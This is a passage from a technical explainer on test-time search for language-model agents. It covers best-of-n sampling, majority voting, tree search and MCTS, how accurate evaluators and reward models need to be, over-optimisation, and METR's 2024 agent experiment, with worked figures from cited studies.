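An action that outranks a share u of all samples becomes at most about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so only actions at the very top of the ranking become n times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen actions gives a divergence of at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, compared with log n if every chosen action had become n times as likely.

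For n = 5 the bound is 0.81 in natural logarithms, so a typical executed action is at most about 2.2 times as likely as before. For n = 100 the bound is 3.6, which corresponds to a factor of at most about 37. The divergence grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. A small divergence suggests that the agent has kept most of the model's other abilities.

Several earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound, sometimes a very loose one. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is accurate when n samples almost never repeat, as with whole patches, and loose when an agent chooses among a few actions. In the bug-fixing example, best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.36, and the bound is 0.43.

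Beirami and colleagues also show that the returns diminish quickly as n grows. The output of best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as ranked by the evaluator. This is because n + 1 independent samples are equally likely to rank highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n. The limit is 83% for five candidates and 95% for twenty.

### Majority vote

Majority vote takes the most frequent of the n samples and needs no evaluator. If the right action has base probability p and all the wrong samples agree with each other, the right action wins when it gets more than half the votes. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the probability for this worst case as a binomial sum:

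P(right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The right action needs fewer votes to win when the wrong samples are spread over many actions. With p = 0.4 and five samples, the right action wins 32% of the time if the wrong samples are all the same, and at least 66% of the time if they all differ, because two votes are then enough.

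The table applies both rules to the bug-fixing agent, with ties in the vote broken at random.

| Action | One sample | Best-of-3, correct ranking | Majority vote of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file again | 50% | 33.5% | 56% |
| Run the tests (right) | 30% | 65.7% | 27.6% |
| Submit | 20% | 0.8% | 16.4% |

Voting makes the agent's most probable action even more likely. With 100 votes, the agent would edit the file about 99% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove the general result. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its base probability, so the most probable answer almost always wins. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right answer approaches zero.

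With enough votes, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They estimate that a vote settles within a few dozen samples, after which further samples use more compute and can lower accuracy.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a right answer on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

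Agreement between samples was also not a reliable sign that the vote was right. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was correct 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. These models were weak at the task, and the formula implies that voting does much less harm when a model is usually right.

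### A worked comparison

Suppose the right action has base probability p and the harness samples five actions. With probability q the evaluator ranks the right action above every wrong one, and otherwise it ranks the right action below all of them. It makes this judgement once per step for all five candidates, so extra samples cannot average out a mistake.

When the evaluator is right, the agent succeeds if at least one of the five samples is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent succeeds only if all five are right, which has probability p⁵. The overall success rate is

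q(1 − (1 − p)⁵) + (1 − q)p⁵

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Majority vote of 5, wrong samples all agree | 6% | 68% | 99% |
| Best-of-5 with q = 0.7 | 47% | 72% | 88% |
| Oracle selection from 5 | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| q at which best-of-5 beats one sample | 30% | 57% | 76% |
| q at which best-of-5 beats the vote | 9% | 66% | 98% |

At a hard step, where a single sample is right with probability p = 0.2, choosing among candidates with even a poor evaluator works better than taking one sample, while voting works much worse. At an easy step, where p = 0.9, voting removes nearly all the errors, but an evaluator that is right 70% of the time adds some. As the number of candidates grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the evaluator's accuracy, q, whatever the model's own reliability. With this evaluator, the success rate of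 an agent that is right 90% of the time by itself would fall toward 70%.

With n candidates, the accuracy the evaluator needs to beat a single sample ranges from 1/n when the model is almost always wrong to 1 − 1/n when it is almost always right. For five candidates, the range is 20% to 80%. The upper end follows from the n-fold limit, since a mistaken evaluator can make a rare wrong action n times as likely. With twenty candidates and a model that almost never errs, the evaluator must be right more than 95% of the time.

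These differences compound over a long task. Over ten steps with p = 0.9, where any wrong action ruins the task, an agent that samples one action per step succeeds 35% of the time. Majority vote succeeds 92% of the time. Best-of-5 with q = 0.7 succeeds only 27% of the time, although it generates five times as many actions as sampling once.

### Correlated errors

The figures for voting assume that the five samples are independent and that p is the same at every step. Samples drawn separately from a fixed context are independent, but p varies between contexts. If p is 0.95 at half the steps and 0.25 at the other half, the average is still 0.6, but a vote of five succeeds 55% of the time instead of 68%, which is worse than a single sample. Best-of-5 with q = 0.7 hardly changes, at 73% instead of 72%, if the evaluator is as accurate at the hard steps as at the easy ones. This assumption is optimistic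 when the same model proposes and scores the actions.

A model also has an average p of 0.9 if each step has a 10% chance of being a kind it always gets wrong, and it always gets the other steps right. Voting then doesn't help, and success on the ten-step task stays at 35% instead of rising to 92%. Researchers call these errors correlated, because if one sample is wrong, other samples from the same context probably are too.

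Bay and Yearick measure the pattern with a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem. For estimating a model's accuracy, n attempts per problem are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, applies the same formula to votes, but Bay and Yearick confine it to estimating accuracy. Whether a vote succeeds depends on which answer is most common, and ρ doesn't measure that.

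Variation between problems also explains why 100 chains solved far fewer Game of 24 puzzles than GPT-4's average success rate implied. Bay and Yearick prove that when the success rate p varies between problems, using its average in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ always overstates how often oracle selection from n chains succeeds.

Giving the samples different instructions, to make their mistakes differ, did not clearly help in a test by Nitarach. The test used 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and a vote over eight attempts per problem. The ordinary prompt solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. An equal mix of four prompting strategies solved 38, and two milder mixes solved 40 each, so the differences were within the noise. The new strategies used alone mostly did worse than the ordinary prompt.

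Nitarach argues that there was no correlation left to remove, because the estimated correlation within each problem was negative in all 19 cases. But the estimator is always negative for a problem with both right and wrong answers among its N attempts, because the formula then reduces to −1/(N − 1). All the reported values match this. The experiment is evidence that varying the prompt didn't help, but it doesn't show why.

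At least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 of those 50 problems, so the verification gap was several problems wide. Part of the gap comes from comparing 20 attempts with eight. In the rest, the model had found the right answer, but that answer lost the vote.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each question in five benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

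Matching wrong answers defeat a vote, but reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics problems, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy for models with and without reasoning. Giving more weight to confident samples did not help either. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model that Althoubi tested reliably beat a plain vote.

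Even with a strong model, repeated runs can make the same mistake, so voting over them may not help. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about what a video implies, while a single call scored 78.5. When Gemini got a question wrong, two or more runs often misread the scene in the same way.

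### Pruning

Pruning a node sets the probability of its whole subtree to zero, whereas best-of-n leaves even the worst-ranked action a small probability, π(a)ⁿ.

If the evaluator wrongly cuts the correct branch with probability c at each level, and its mistakes are independent, a correct path survives d levels with probability (1 − c)ᵈ. With c = 0.1 and five levels, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The correct thought also has to be among the candidates. If it has base probability 0.3 and the harness samples five thoughts per state, it appears 83% of the time, and the chance of the path surviving all five levels falls to about 24%.

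Keeping several branches makes a wrong cut less likely at each level, because the correct state only has to rank among the top few. If keeping more states reduces c from 10% to 2%, the path survives five levels 90% of the time instead of 59%. Keeping several branches also lets the search follow more than one correct path where several exist. If two paths each survive 59% of the time and the evaluator's mistakes on them are independent, at least one survives 83% of the time. The search through 4, 9, 10 and 13 survived a wrong cut because it was also following another correct path.

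Extra branches help much less when the evaluator makes the same mistake on all of them. GPT-4 wrongly rejected a rare crossword answer, for example, and would do so again on any branch containing that word. Backtracking doesn't fix this, because it doesn't return to pruned thoughts. The surviving branches also use computation at every level, and the harness still has to choose the right one at the end.

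### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search makes its decision gradually instead of cutting branches once. It is the search method in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The search runs many simulations from the current state. In each one, it moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken action a, π(a) is the action's probability under the base policy, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, N is the total number of simulations at that state, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the base policy and that few simulations have taken. When a simulation reaches a new state, the evaluator estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages along the path. At the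 end, the agent executes each action with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that took it.

The AlphaZero team designed this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting proportions closely follow the distribution y that maximises

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ y), with λ shrinking roughly as c/√N

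The first term is the expected value of the action, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so the agent stays close to the base policy when there are few simulations and relies more on the estimated values when there are many. The solution is y(a) = λπ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

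Suppose the bug-fixing agent's search estimates values of 0.8 for running the tests, 0.5 for editing and 0.1 for submitting. With c = 1 and the values held fixed, the formula gives these distributions:

| Simulations | Edit | Run the tests | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 15% | 82% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 98% | 0.3% |

The real proportions lag behind this solution because each simulation adds only one visit. Grill and colleagues found that acting on the exact solution beat acting on the visit counts on Atari games and control tasks, especially when the number of simulations was small. This matters for a language model agent, which can seldom run many simulations. A larger budget also makes the agent depend more on the evaluator. If the estimated values for editing and testing were swapped, 10,000 simulations would make the agent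 almost certain to edit.

The value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with a toy game in which the player can go left and receive 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. If the base policy chooses at random, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so a method that rescores only the first move and uses the base policy to guess what follows would go left. But a player who also searches at the second choice will almost always take the 2. When Frankston and Howard applied the formula at both states with 1,003 simulations, the estimated value of going right rose to 1.98, and the agent went right 98.4% of the time.

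### When the search sees only sampled actions

In a board game, the rules list every legal move, so the search can in principle try any of them. There is therefore no n-fold limit on how much it can raise a move's probability. A move with a base probability of 0.1% and a value 0.3 higher than every alternative would get about 67% of the probability after 100 simulations if its value were known from the start. In practice, the search would probably not have tried such an unlikely move by then.

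A language model agent can write any command, so the search has to work with a sample of actions. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) showed that the search should replace the base policy's probabilities with weights that account for how it drew the sample. If the harness samples from the base policy, each action's weight is its share of the sample. For example, if three out of five samples are edits and two are test runs, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these weights by the base probabilities would count the model's preferences twice. Hubert and colleagues proved that the result approaches a search over all actions as the sample grows.

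Small samples worked well in their experiments. In Go, which has 362 possible moves, sampling 50 at each state was nearly as strong as searching them all. In the video game Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few and three were nearly enough. But they also trained the network on the results of its own searches, which taught it to propose good moves, and added random noise so that unlikely moves were sometimes tried. A fixed language model gets no such training. If it proposes an action 1% of the time, that action is missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time, and the search then gives it zero probability, however many simulations follow.

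### Lowering the temperature and retraining

Lowering the temperature also changes the probabilities without changing the weights. It raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If each of the bug-fixing agent's actions were a single token, τ = 0.5 would make it edit 66% of the time, run the tests 24% and submit 11%. Like majority vote, this favours what is already likely. No setting below 1 can make testing more likely than editing, because that requires new information, such as an evaluator's score.

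For actions many tokens long, lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to voting either. It sharpens each token's distribution separately, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs, as Karan and Du (2025) show in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose one first token leads to a single action with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different actions with probability 0.2 each. A large vote would almost always choose the single action because it is the most likely. But the other first token is more likely, at 0.6, so lowering the temperature favors it. At τ = 0.5, the single action's probability falls from 40% to 31%, and at τ = 0 it falls to zero. Squaring the probabilities of whole actions and renormalizing would instead raise it to 57%.

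Karan and Du built a sampler that aims for this sharper distribution over whole outputs. It repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards, then keeps or rejects the new version, mainly based on the probability the model assigns to it. The sampler used no evaluator and no training, but it nearly matched reinforcement-learning-trained versions of the same models on a mathematics benchmark and beat them on a programming benchmark. At least for these small models, the base policy already contained much of the ability that the training brought out.

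Retraining changes the base policy itself. Sessa and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, so that a single sample would be about as good as the best of n. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Best-of-n is the exact solution when the reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of samples an action beats and the penalty weight is 1/(n − 1). Drawing more candidates therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

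Unlike search, training can build on its own results. Suppose a model is trained for ten rounds, each time to imitate best-of-2 sampling from the previous round's model. This amounts to best-of-1,024 without ever drawing 1,024 candidates for one action. Any mistakes in the evaluator compound in the same way, and the new weights also affect the model's behaviour in every other context. Search leaves the model unchanged, but the harness has to draw extra samples at every step.

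## The evaluator that scores and prunes branches

The evaluator's accuracy, which the previous section treated as a fixed number, depends on what information the evaluator gets and how much of an attempt is complete when it gives a score.

### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is the model that proposed the candidates, prompted again to judge them, as in Tree of Thoughts. The harness can ask the model for a label or a number, or ask whether a program is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. But a model often can't recognise a mistake that comes from a gap in its own knowledge, as when GPT-4 rejected rare crossword words. A different model may have different gaps, but it usually judges from the same text.

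A reward model is trained to output a score. An outcome reward model scores finished answers, and a process reward model scores each step. *trajectory-judge* (2026) summarises earlier research in mathematics, which found that feedback on individual steps trains better evaluators than feedback on final answers. To compare whole solutions, the harness has to combine the step scores into one number, for example by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or using only the last.

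Other evaluators use evidence from outside the text. The harness can run a program and collect its output, error messages or test results. It can also give tools to a model judge so that the judge can inspect what the agent changed, and *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests such judges. An exact checker is a program that applies the definition of success directly, like the few lines of code that verify a Game of 24 answer.

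| Evaluator | What it judges from | Can it score an unfinished branch? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, prompted again | The text of the branch | Yes, but the score is a guess |
| Another model | The same text, sometimes with tools | Yes, but the score is a guess |
| Outcome reward model | A finished answer | No |
| Process reward model | The steps so far | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Tests and other execution feedback | What happens when the code or action runs | Only if the unfinished work can run |
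| Exact checker | An answer and the rules of the task | Seldom |

Some evaluators can score only a complete attempt. To use one on an unfinished branch, the harness can have the model finish the branch several times, score the endings, and pass the result back to the branch. This is the simulation step in many versions of Monte Carlo tree search, and it requires many extra model calls. Exact checkers for unfinished work exist mainly for puzzles that an ordinary program could solve, such as the Game of 24.

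### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much three methods depend on the evaluator, which they call a discriminator. They used CodeLlama-13B, a small code model from 2023, to generate candidate SQL queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from the harder Bird benchmark, and candidate Python programs for 500 GSM8K math problems.

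Re-ranking is best-of-n applied to complete programs. Iterative correction starts the same way and then has the model revise the best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds. Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It extends the highest-scoring partial program, has the model complete each extension, and scores each extension by its best completion.

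To control the evaluator's accuracy, Chen and colleagues simulated an evaluator with access to the right answer. With probability τ it returned the correct score s, and otherwise it returned the inverted score 1 − s.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator's accuracy, τ, rose. Iterative correction was mostly no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. Tree search did worse than both at accuracies of 80% and below, but improved sharply at 90%, where it began to beat them. On the SQL tasks, every method needed an accuracy of about 80% to beat a single greedily decoded program. Tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

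Chen and colleagues gave the real evaluators pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often each evaluator scored the correct one higher, so guessing would get 50%. CodeLlama-13B got 58% on Spider, 49% on Bird and 62% on GSM8K. On the same datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67%, 64% and 72%, and GPT-4 Turbo got 77%, 76% and 94%. Only GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K passed 90%, and it was left out of the full comparison of methods because of its cost.

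The table shows the share of tasks each combination solved. The middle group used a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B as evaluator on the SQL tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K. Both evaluators had access to execution results.

| Evaluator | Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One greedy program | 62.3% | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B judging its own programs | Re-ranking | 57.5% | 13.3% | 39.7% |
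| | Iterative correction | 51.7% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| | Tree search | 55.5% | 13.3% | 41.0% |
| Stronger evaluator with execution results | Re-ranking | 70.3% | 23.7% | 47.6% |
| | Iterative correction | 68.0% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
| | Tree search | 67.5% | 21.7% | 51.0% |
| Perfect simulated evaluator | Re-ranking | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| | Iterative correction | 76.0% | 32.7% | 66.0% |
| | Tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% |

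Tree search was so slow that its GSM8K results cover only 100 problems. With the real evaluators, neither iterative correction nor tree search was significantly better than re-ranking on any task.

Chen and colleagues then examined the tasks that re-ranking solved but a more complex method did not. Evaluator errors caused at least half of these failures for every method and dataset. In the rest, the search ended before it found a correct program. On Spider, iterative correction failed on 37 questions that re-ranking got right. In 15 of them, it wrote the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

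The 10.2% on GSM8K has a similar cause. When the harness asked CodeLlama to fix a program, the model copied it and added a prose explanation. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score, but it also stopped the program from running.

### What running the code adds

Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly. In 25 of them, the higher-ranked query could not run. They therefore had the harness assign zero to any program that failed to run, and also gave the evaluator the first rows of the query's result.

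| Accuracy of the evaluator at ranking pairs | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, program text only | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| With a check that the program runs | 78.7% | 78.8% | 64.5% |
| With the execution result as well | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |

On both SQL tasks, CodeLlama-13B with execution results was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo without them. Execution results helped less on GSM8K, probably because a wrong solution to a school math problem usually still runs and prints a number. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as evaluator, checking whether programs ran also cut tree search on Bird from 405 seconds per question to 263, because programs that failed dropped out early. Tree search was still slower than re-ranking, which took 18 seconds.

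Execution feedback is incomplete evidence. *trajectory-judge* cites studies in which automatic checks of the final state gave credit to customer-service agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing.

The 90% threshold is specific to this experiment, which used a weak generator, short programs and only five samples at a time. As the previous section showed, the accuracy an evaluator needs also depends on how reliable the model is without it. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real evaluator tends to make the same mistake on similar candidates. But the reason tree search is sensitive to evaluator errors applies more widely. A method that relies on the evaluator at every step has more chances to go wrong than one that uses it once at the end.

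### How well models judge agents

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models judge the steps of agents that use tools. The tasks included web research, function calls and customer service. Two people separately labelled each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or harmful, and they agreed 89.1% of the time.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of trajectories. GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 71.0% and 57.5%, and the best open model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. Stronger models have come out since.

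These figures probably overstate how well the same models would guide a search. Each model had the whole trajectory in its prompt, including what happened after the step in question. In a search, the evaluator has to score a step before most of its consequences are known.

The models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely too often labeled steps as correct, especially neutral ones. An evaluator with this bias wastes computation on bad branches but rarely prunes a good one.

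*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the opposite bias in judges of web agents, using 292 complete trajectories with expert labels. When the language model judges called an attempt successful, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the successful attempts. A harness that kept only the attempts they approved would discard between a third and two thirds of the successes. Kev-4B, a small model built to output decisions directly, recognised 88% of the successes, but only 65% of the attempts it approved had succeeded.

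The judges were good at detecting when an agent was repeating itself, so repetition is a fairly safe reason to prune a branch. They were poor at detecting unintended side effects, such as a changed setting, though the sample contained few of these.

Judges like these can still help choose among finished attempts. In Fan and colleagues' test on questions from GAIA, a web research benchmark, the best method picked a successful attempt out of eight 64% of the time, compared with 49% for majority vote and 77% for oracle selection.

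### Process reward models in tree search

A process reward model seems well suited to tree search because it is designed to score unfinished work. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model made for it.

Best-of-8, using only the score of each solution's last step, solved 72.7% of the problems on average. Beam search with four branches solved 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-8, and both generated considerably more tokens. A simpler search that always followed the highest-scoring next step solved 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. Oracle selection, which picks a correct solution whenever one of the eight is correct, reached 79.8%, so the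 model sometimes wrote a correct solution that the evaluator did not rank first.

Cinquin and colleagues found that a process reward model's scores were less reliable at earlier steps, where a tree search needs them most. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on kinds of problems that were not in the reward model's training data. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree methods. The study tested only one pair of models, so a better process reward model could change the result.

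### Training an evaluator from search

A value model estimates how likely a state is to lead to success. Training one normally requires a record of which attempts succeeded, which takes a lot of effort to collect for tasks such as web browsing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports difficulty training a value model precise enough to guide each step of a tree search.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, introduced a method called self-taught lookahead that does not need to know which attempts succeeded. It uses the fact that the value of a state is easier to judge after looking at what comes next:

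1. The harness runs a tree search on some training tasks, using an untrained language model V as the evaluator.
2. At each state s, it takes the highest score among the next states s′ and uses this as a better estimate of the value of s, y(s) = γ · max V(s′), where γ is a discount factor.
3. It writes a training example containing the best next action, the state that action led to, the evaluator's reason for scoring that state highly, and y(s).
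4. It fine-tunes the model to produce all of this from s alone.

The trained evaluator writes a prediction of what will happen one step ahead before it gives a score. It learns from how the environment responds, for example whether a close button on a web page shuts a window or abandons the whole task.

Mendes and Ritter tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the evaluator, using about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks. At each step, GPT-3.5 proposed actions and the agent took the one the evaluator scored highest. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On 500 new tasks, the agent solved 26.4% with the Llama evaluator before fine-tuning and 36.6% after. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, it solved 40.6%.

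The written reasons seem to have helped. In a smaller test, training on the numerical values alone raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, while training on the full examples raised it to 42%. Inference with the trained evaluator was also about 37 times cheaper than with LATS, an earlier agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the agent visited about half as many pages.

On the Game of 24, four rounds of training made the small model at least as good an evaluator as GPT-4o. On WebShop, a second round did not help, because the model could not predict more than one page ahead. A more basic limit is that the method passes judgements about later states back to earlier ones, so if the model misjudges a finished purchase, training spreads that mistake to them.

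Other methods train on known outcomes. *PROPA* (2025), which handles questions about images, trains a process reward model on data from successful Monte Carlo search trees. In later searches, this model's score replaces the simulations otherwise needed to finish each branch.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

As the previous section showed, comparing more candidates also turns up more of the evaluator's mistakes, even when those mistakes are purely random. Suppose only one branch can still succeed, and it should score higher than each dead end by two standard deviations of the evaluator's random error. It will outscore a single dead end 92% of the time, but it will outscore all of 15 dead ends only about 60% of the time, because any of them could get a high score by luck. If the search keeps one branch and repeats this choice at five steps, it stays on a successful path about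 7% of the time.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves general results of this kind for process reward models. When the base policy rarely proposes a good step, extra candidates can do more harm than good, because most of them are dead ends. Keeping several branches reduces the risk but does not remove it.

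Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. In its mildest form, each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error vary equally, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The best of 100 candidates would score about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above average but would really be only about 1.8 above. Extra candidates would still improve the result on average, but by less than the increase in scores.

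In real experiments, performance often falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then ran best-of-n with a small model as the evaluator and had the large one score the winners. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell, following the formula

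R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the base policy, about log n − 1 for large n, and α and β are constants that depend on the evaluator. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved the true score.

Simple random error would not make the true score fall, so some of the evaluator's errors must be of another kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. The evaluator's top-ranked response out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution that looked careful but reached the wrong number and ignored the required answer format. Such responses are uncommon, so best-of-n with a small n rarely finds one.

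Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy on GSM8K rose to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates.

Their remedy, called caution, lowers the score of unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the harness subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 candidates.

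| How the harness chooses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since the penalty favours responses in the usual format. A drawback for agents is that the penalty would also lower the score of a correct action that the model rarely proposes.

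Another remedy limits how far the choice can move from the base policy. Sriraman and Block do this by picking at random among the top scorers. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier method of this type, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), prevents the decline but rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

Joo and Klabjan change how tree search chooses which branches to keep. Similar branches tend to share the same scoring error, so keeping the top scorers can leave only versions of one mistake. Their method keeps the set of branches with the highest total score after a penalty for similarity. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of candidates. They report an average relative gain of 17–35%, but much of it comes from two contests with only 30 problems each.

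The more direct remedy is a better evaluator, but gains grow slowly with more training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model an evaluator trained on M pairwise comparisons that picks from normally distributed candidates. They prove that the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the allowed divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so increasing n stops helping once n is comparable to the number of relevant training comparisons.

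Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192. The best true score closely followed the predicted √log M curve, where M is the number of training comparisons. Ignoring constants, that 500-fold increase in training data would raise the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

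## Sampling several actions and choosing one at each step

The simplest way to add search to an agent is to sample several actions at each step and choose one to execute.

```
take_step(context, n):
    candidates = n actions sampled from the model, all from the same context
    options = candidates, with equivalent actions merged
    chosen = the option that a vote, a judge or a reward model picks
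    observation = execute(chosen)
    return context + chosen + observation
```

The harness discards the other candidate actions before running them, so it never has to undo one. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that other kinds of search require restoring an earlier state or running several copies of the environment, which an agent working on a user's own computer often can't do. The drawback is that the evaluator has to judge each action from its text alone.

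### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built a GPT-4 agent that sampled eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

METR tested how much it could improve an agent without a better underlying model, using 195 tasks that included programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and science questions. A simple GPT-4 agent that could only run shell commands and Python solved 30% of them. METR then changed the message format and prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally added the reward model. The resulting agent solved 38%. Both figures have a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

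The 8 points combine the effects of every change, so they don't show how much choosing among eight actions contributed. The reward model also roughly doubled the tokens per step in METR's accounting, since it had to read everything the agent read. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weighted score, so the test may be weak evidence about long tasks, where better choices at each step have more chance to add up.

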